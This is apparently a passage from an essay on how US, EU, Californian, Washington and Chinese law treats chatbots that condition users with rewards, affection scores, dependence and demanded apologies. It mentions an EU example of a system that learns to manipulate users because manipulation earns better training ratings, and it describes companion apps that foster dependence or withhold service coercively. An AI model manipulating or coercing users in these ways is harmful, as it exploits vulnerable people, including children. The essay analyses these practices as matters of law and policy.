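The judges who limited reward programmes in the 1970s were applying the United States Constitution, which mostly restrains governments. Alabama had to give its patients meals and beds because it had locked them up, and the Bureau of Prisons had to give START's prisoners a hearing because it was a government agency worsening their conditions. A company that runs a chatbot has not confined its users, and they have no constitutional right to a reply. The company usually owes them only what its contract and statutes require. It writes the contract, so it has a good deal of control over the baseline.

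### When a chatbot acts for the state

The law differs when a government uses a chatbot to carry out its own duties. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a private doctor treating prisoners under contract with North Carolina was acting for the state. The prisoners could not go to another doctor. The same reasoning would probably cover a company whose chatbot handled prisoners' requests for medical care. If the chatbot delayed a request until the prisoner was polite, the prison would be withholding care it owed.

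Since *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), American welfare agencies have had to offer a hearing before they cut off payments, so an agency's chatbot could not lawfully respond to swearing by freezing someone's payments without a hearing. Public schools are also state bodies, but a pupil would have to show that the chatbot withheld something the school owed, such as help that a disability plan required. Patients in a private hospital would mostly have to rely on contract, negligence and licensing rules.

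### Manipulation under Article 5

The European Union's AI Act applies to both companies and public bodies. Article 5 bans certain practices, and the bans took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Two days later, the European Commission published its *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, but they contain the most detailed official discussion of reward schedules in AI products. The Commission wants regulators to read the bans narrowly because fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

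Article 5(1)(a) bans an AI system only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These aim to distort someone's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision. The person then decides something they would not otherwise have decided.
3. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

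The ban can apply even if the company did not intend to manipulate anyone. One of the Commission's examples is a system that learns to manipulate because doing so earns better ratings in training, and the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues' paper on this danger. A company can still avoid the ban if the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions. Telling users about the technique does not always exempt the company, because the ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist.

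For the second condition, the Commission borrows a test from EU consumer law. A regulator asks whether the technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average member of the group it affects, and does not have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained would pass this test too easily, because it behaved well towards 98 per cent of its simulated users. But the Commission also lets regulators consider particular individuals when the manipulation is personalised.

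Whether harm is significant depends on its severity, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it accumulates or can be reversed. The Commission gives two examples of companion apps. An app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour could cause significant harm, including suicide. An app that uses a human-like manner to be more engaging is outside the ban if it is not likely to cause unhealthy attachment or other serious harm.

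### Children, loneliness and social scores

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. Significant harm is still required, but a regulator does not have to show that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision.

Two of the European Commission's examples concern children and rewards. In one, a toy offers digital rewards and praise for completing increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. In the other, a game analyses each child's behaviour and gives "personalised and unpredictable rewards" through "addictive reinforcement schedules" to keep the child playing. Toys and games that offer rewards without seriously harming children remain legal.

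Loneliness does not count as a specific social or economic situation, because anyone can be lonely. A company that exploits lonely adults may still breach Article 5(1)(a), but only if a regulator can also prove that their decision-making was impaired. This gap matters because isolated heavy users are probably the people who find it hardest to leave a companion app.

Article 5(1)(c) bans some kinds of social scoring. It applies when an AI system rates people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads to worse treatment. The treatment must also either occur in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. The ban covers private companies, and it covers rewards because favouring some people means treating others less well.

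The Commission accepts a shopping site that gives faster refunds to customers who buy a lot and return little, partly because everyone else can still use the standard returns process. This is the same idea as Wexler's extras above the *Wyatt* baseline, and it has the same weakness, because the site could slow down the standard process to make the fast one more attractive, much as the therapist did when he put dinner through a blender. By contrast, the Commission considers it illegal for a city to withdraw benefits from residents because they returned library books late or volunteered too little.

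### An affection score and a demanded apology

Article 5 probably wouldn't prohibit Ani's affection score when the user is an adult. The score's hidden grading rules might count as a manipulative technique, especially because they move users from small talk to sexual compliments. But a regulator would also need evidence that the score impairs users' decisions and is likely to cause significant harm, and nobody seems to have tested either.

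The case is stronger for a 14-year-old. The European Commission recommends a precautionary approach where children may suffer serious harm. Streaks that kept a child in sexual conversations late into the night would be much closer to its example of an addictive game, though the match is imperfect because Ani's outfits unlock at set levels rather than at random.

The score also looks like social scoring, since it rates a person's behavior over time. However, a low score only leads to a sadder voice and a locked outfit within the same app. The case would be different if the company sold the scores to a bank that used them to decide on loans.

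A company might block a user's new chats until the user apologises to the chatbot for being rude. This is more obviously an attempt to control behaviour, yet it fits Article 5(1)(a) less well. The company states its demand openly, so the user understands the choice. The Commission mentions coercion as one way of distorting behaviour, but the Article's list of techniques does not include plain threats. Being unable to use a chatbot for an evening is also unlikely to be significant harm.

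The rules on social scoring would not cover a block that followed a single outburst. If a company recorded a user's rudeness for months and then locked their account, which was full of paid work, it would have to show a regulator that the penalty was justified and proportionate. A subscriber might have a stronger case under EU consumer law, which bans aggressive commercial practices whether or not they cause significant harm.

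Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act comes closest to a ban on coercive conditioning. One example of a prohibited system is a robot for older people that forces them to do things against their will and seriously damages their mental health. A voice assistant that left a disabled person without heating until they said "please" would very likely be prohibited too.

### How California dropped its clause on rewards

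CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025) reproduces successive versions of a California bill by state senator Steve Padilla. The first version would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding minors "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". Psychologists call these variable interval and variable ratio reinforcement schedules. The same clause also covered "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates".

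A later version extended the clause to users of all ages but limited it to companion chatbots. One analysis for the California Legislature used the technical term "variable reinforcement schedule". By 4 September 2025, the bill no longer contained the clause or a requirement for regular independent audits.

The floor analysis of that version, California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), gives no reason for the change. It records objections from a coalition led by TechNet, a technology trade group, to the bill's definitions, the cost of reporting and audits, and users' right to sue, but none to the reward clause. Still, the clause would have been difficult to apply, because almost any improvement to a product encourages people to use it more, and a chatbot's replies vary in warmth even if nobody has planned a reward schedule. A narrower clause on points, gifts and unlocked features would have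 avoided much of this difficulty.

The same analysis still includes a letter of support praising the bill for "reducing coercive actions by the chatbot that could lead to addiction", although by then the bill did little about such actions.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor signed on 13 October 2025, requires chatbot operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might be misled, and to have a protocol for conversations about suicide. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. The law excludes game characters that talk only about the game, and smart speakers that do not build a relationship with the user. People who suffer an injury from a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

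### Other chatbot laws

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Rules on rewards, dependence or leaving |
|---|---|---|
| New York's S3008C | In force | None on rewards; it requires reminders that the companion is a computer, and referrals to crisis services |
| Washington's HB 2225 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Restricts manipulative ways of prolonging an emotional relationship with a minor |
| Oregon's SB 1546 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Restricts some manipulative tactics, for minors only |
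| China's interim measures on human-like AI services | In force since 15 July 2026 | Bar providers from aiming to make users of any age dependent, and from obstructing their exit |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Not law | The Commission has planned a proposal that would deal with addictive design |

Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots is also mainly about disclosure, advertising and users' data.

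Washington's law contains some of what California dropped. According to Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots* (2026), a companion chatbot may not prompt a minor to come back for emotional support, praise them excessively or imitate a romantic partner. LexBlog adds that it may not ask for purchases framed as necessary to keep the relationship going. That last rule covers something close to a threat, since the child could lose a companion they already have. The Washington State Legislature's original bill, *HB 2225*, required operators to prohibit these techniques, but a later version, *ESHB 2225*, requires only "reasonable measures" to prohibit them.

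Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) lists reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment among the practices that Washington and Oregon restrict for minors. It points out that no American statute protects adults from dependence as China's rules do. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, demanded information about companion chatbots from seven companies in September 2025, but almost a year later it had brought no enforcement actions.

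### China's rules on dependence

China's measures apply to AI services that imitate a person and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. They deal directly with the designs that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. According to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), when a user asks to leave by button, voice or keyword, the provider must stop promptly and may not hold them up by continuing the conversation. Users can copy their chat records, so they lose a little less by leaving. Providers may not make it a goal to control users' psychology, and they may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative.

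The main rule on dependence is less clear. In City-Yuwa's translation, Article 8 bars providers from pandering to users so that they become dependent *and* their real relationships suffer. Just Security reads these as alternatives. On City-Yuwa's reading, a regulator would have to prove damage to a friendship or marriage as well as dependence, which would be much harder than proving dependence alone. Neither reading mentions reward schedules, so an affection score is not illegal in itself.

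The measures also hurt some of the people they were meant to protect. Two of China's largest AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, shut down their users' custom companions, some of which imitated dead relatives, around the day the rules took effect. Users had about ten days' notice. Providers must normally announce a shutdown in advance, but the measures set no minimum notice and don't require providers to help users through it. A gradual withdrawal would have been kinder, particularly as smaller apps kept running, according to Just Security.

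The Chinese rules probably would not apply to Ani. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) considers it unlikely that they cover providers based abroad. The rules also exclude educational services that do not involve a continuing emotional relationship, such as most AI tutors.

### What the companies promise

AI companies also set their own rules for how their models should behave. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, called the Model Spec, prohibited manipulating users in pursuit of an agenda and discouraged replies that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model.

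The test for reliance on Claude in Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, is whether users would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who relies on Claude for emotional support may also want other support in their life. The constitution also rejects influence that exploits psychological weaknesses.

It also sets minimums for businesses that build products on Claude. These businesses can restrict what Claude helps with, but Claude should still tell users what it cannot help with, so they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information when a life is at risk. It should also refuse to manipulate users against their interests through false urgency or threats. As with the *Wyatt* standards, users do not have to earn these protections. But the protections are a company's instructions to a model, so the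 company can rewrite them and no judge can order Claude to follow them.

### Vagueness, free speech and enforcement

TechNet mainly objected that SB 243 didn't make clear which products it covered. It asked whether a chatbot that conducts a practice job interview is meeting "a user's social needs". *A View from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, raises a similar worry that Washington's definition will cover ordinary business chatbots as they become more conversational.

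Legislators could reduce this problem by regulating particular techniques instead of a type of product. A rule against any chatbot asking for money to save a relationship is fairly easy to understand. "Excessive praise" is much harder to define, and "dependence" is harder still, because someone can talk to a companion chatbot every day without being worse off.

In the United States, companies can also argue that such laws restrict speech. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors because games are protected speech. A ban on praising teenagers too much may be vulnerable to the same argument, since it regulates what a chatbot may say. A rule about when points or outfits unlock is easier to defend because it concerns how the product works more than any message. Whether chatbot output counts as speech is unsettled. In May 2025, at an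 early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as speech, and the parties settled before an appeals court could rule.

TechNet also feared lawsuits against companies over trivial faults, such as a reminder that failed to appear after three hours, and wanted only the attorney general to enforce the law. But SB 243 lets people sue only if they have been injured, and one missed reminder would rarely injure anyone. Users may face the harder task, since they must connect a real injury to something the law requires.

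The highest fine under China's measures is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is trivial for the owner of Doubao. But Chinese regulators can also shut a service down, and app stores must check a companion app's filings before listing it. The EU's fines are far larger, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement as highly fragmented across many authorities.

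Regulators can enforce these penalties only if they can detect the conditioning. Neither a user who gets an unusually tender message nor a regulator reading that one conversation can tell whether a reward schedule produced it. The regulator would need the app's settings or records from many users. The audits that California removed from SB 243 could have provided them. China requires providers to submit safety assessments, but according to Just Security, emotional dependence is not one of the categories they must assess.
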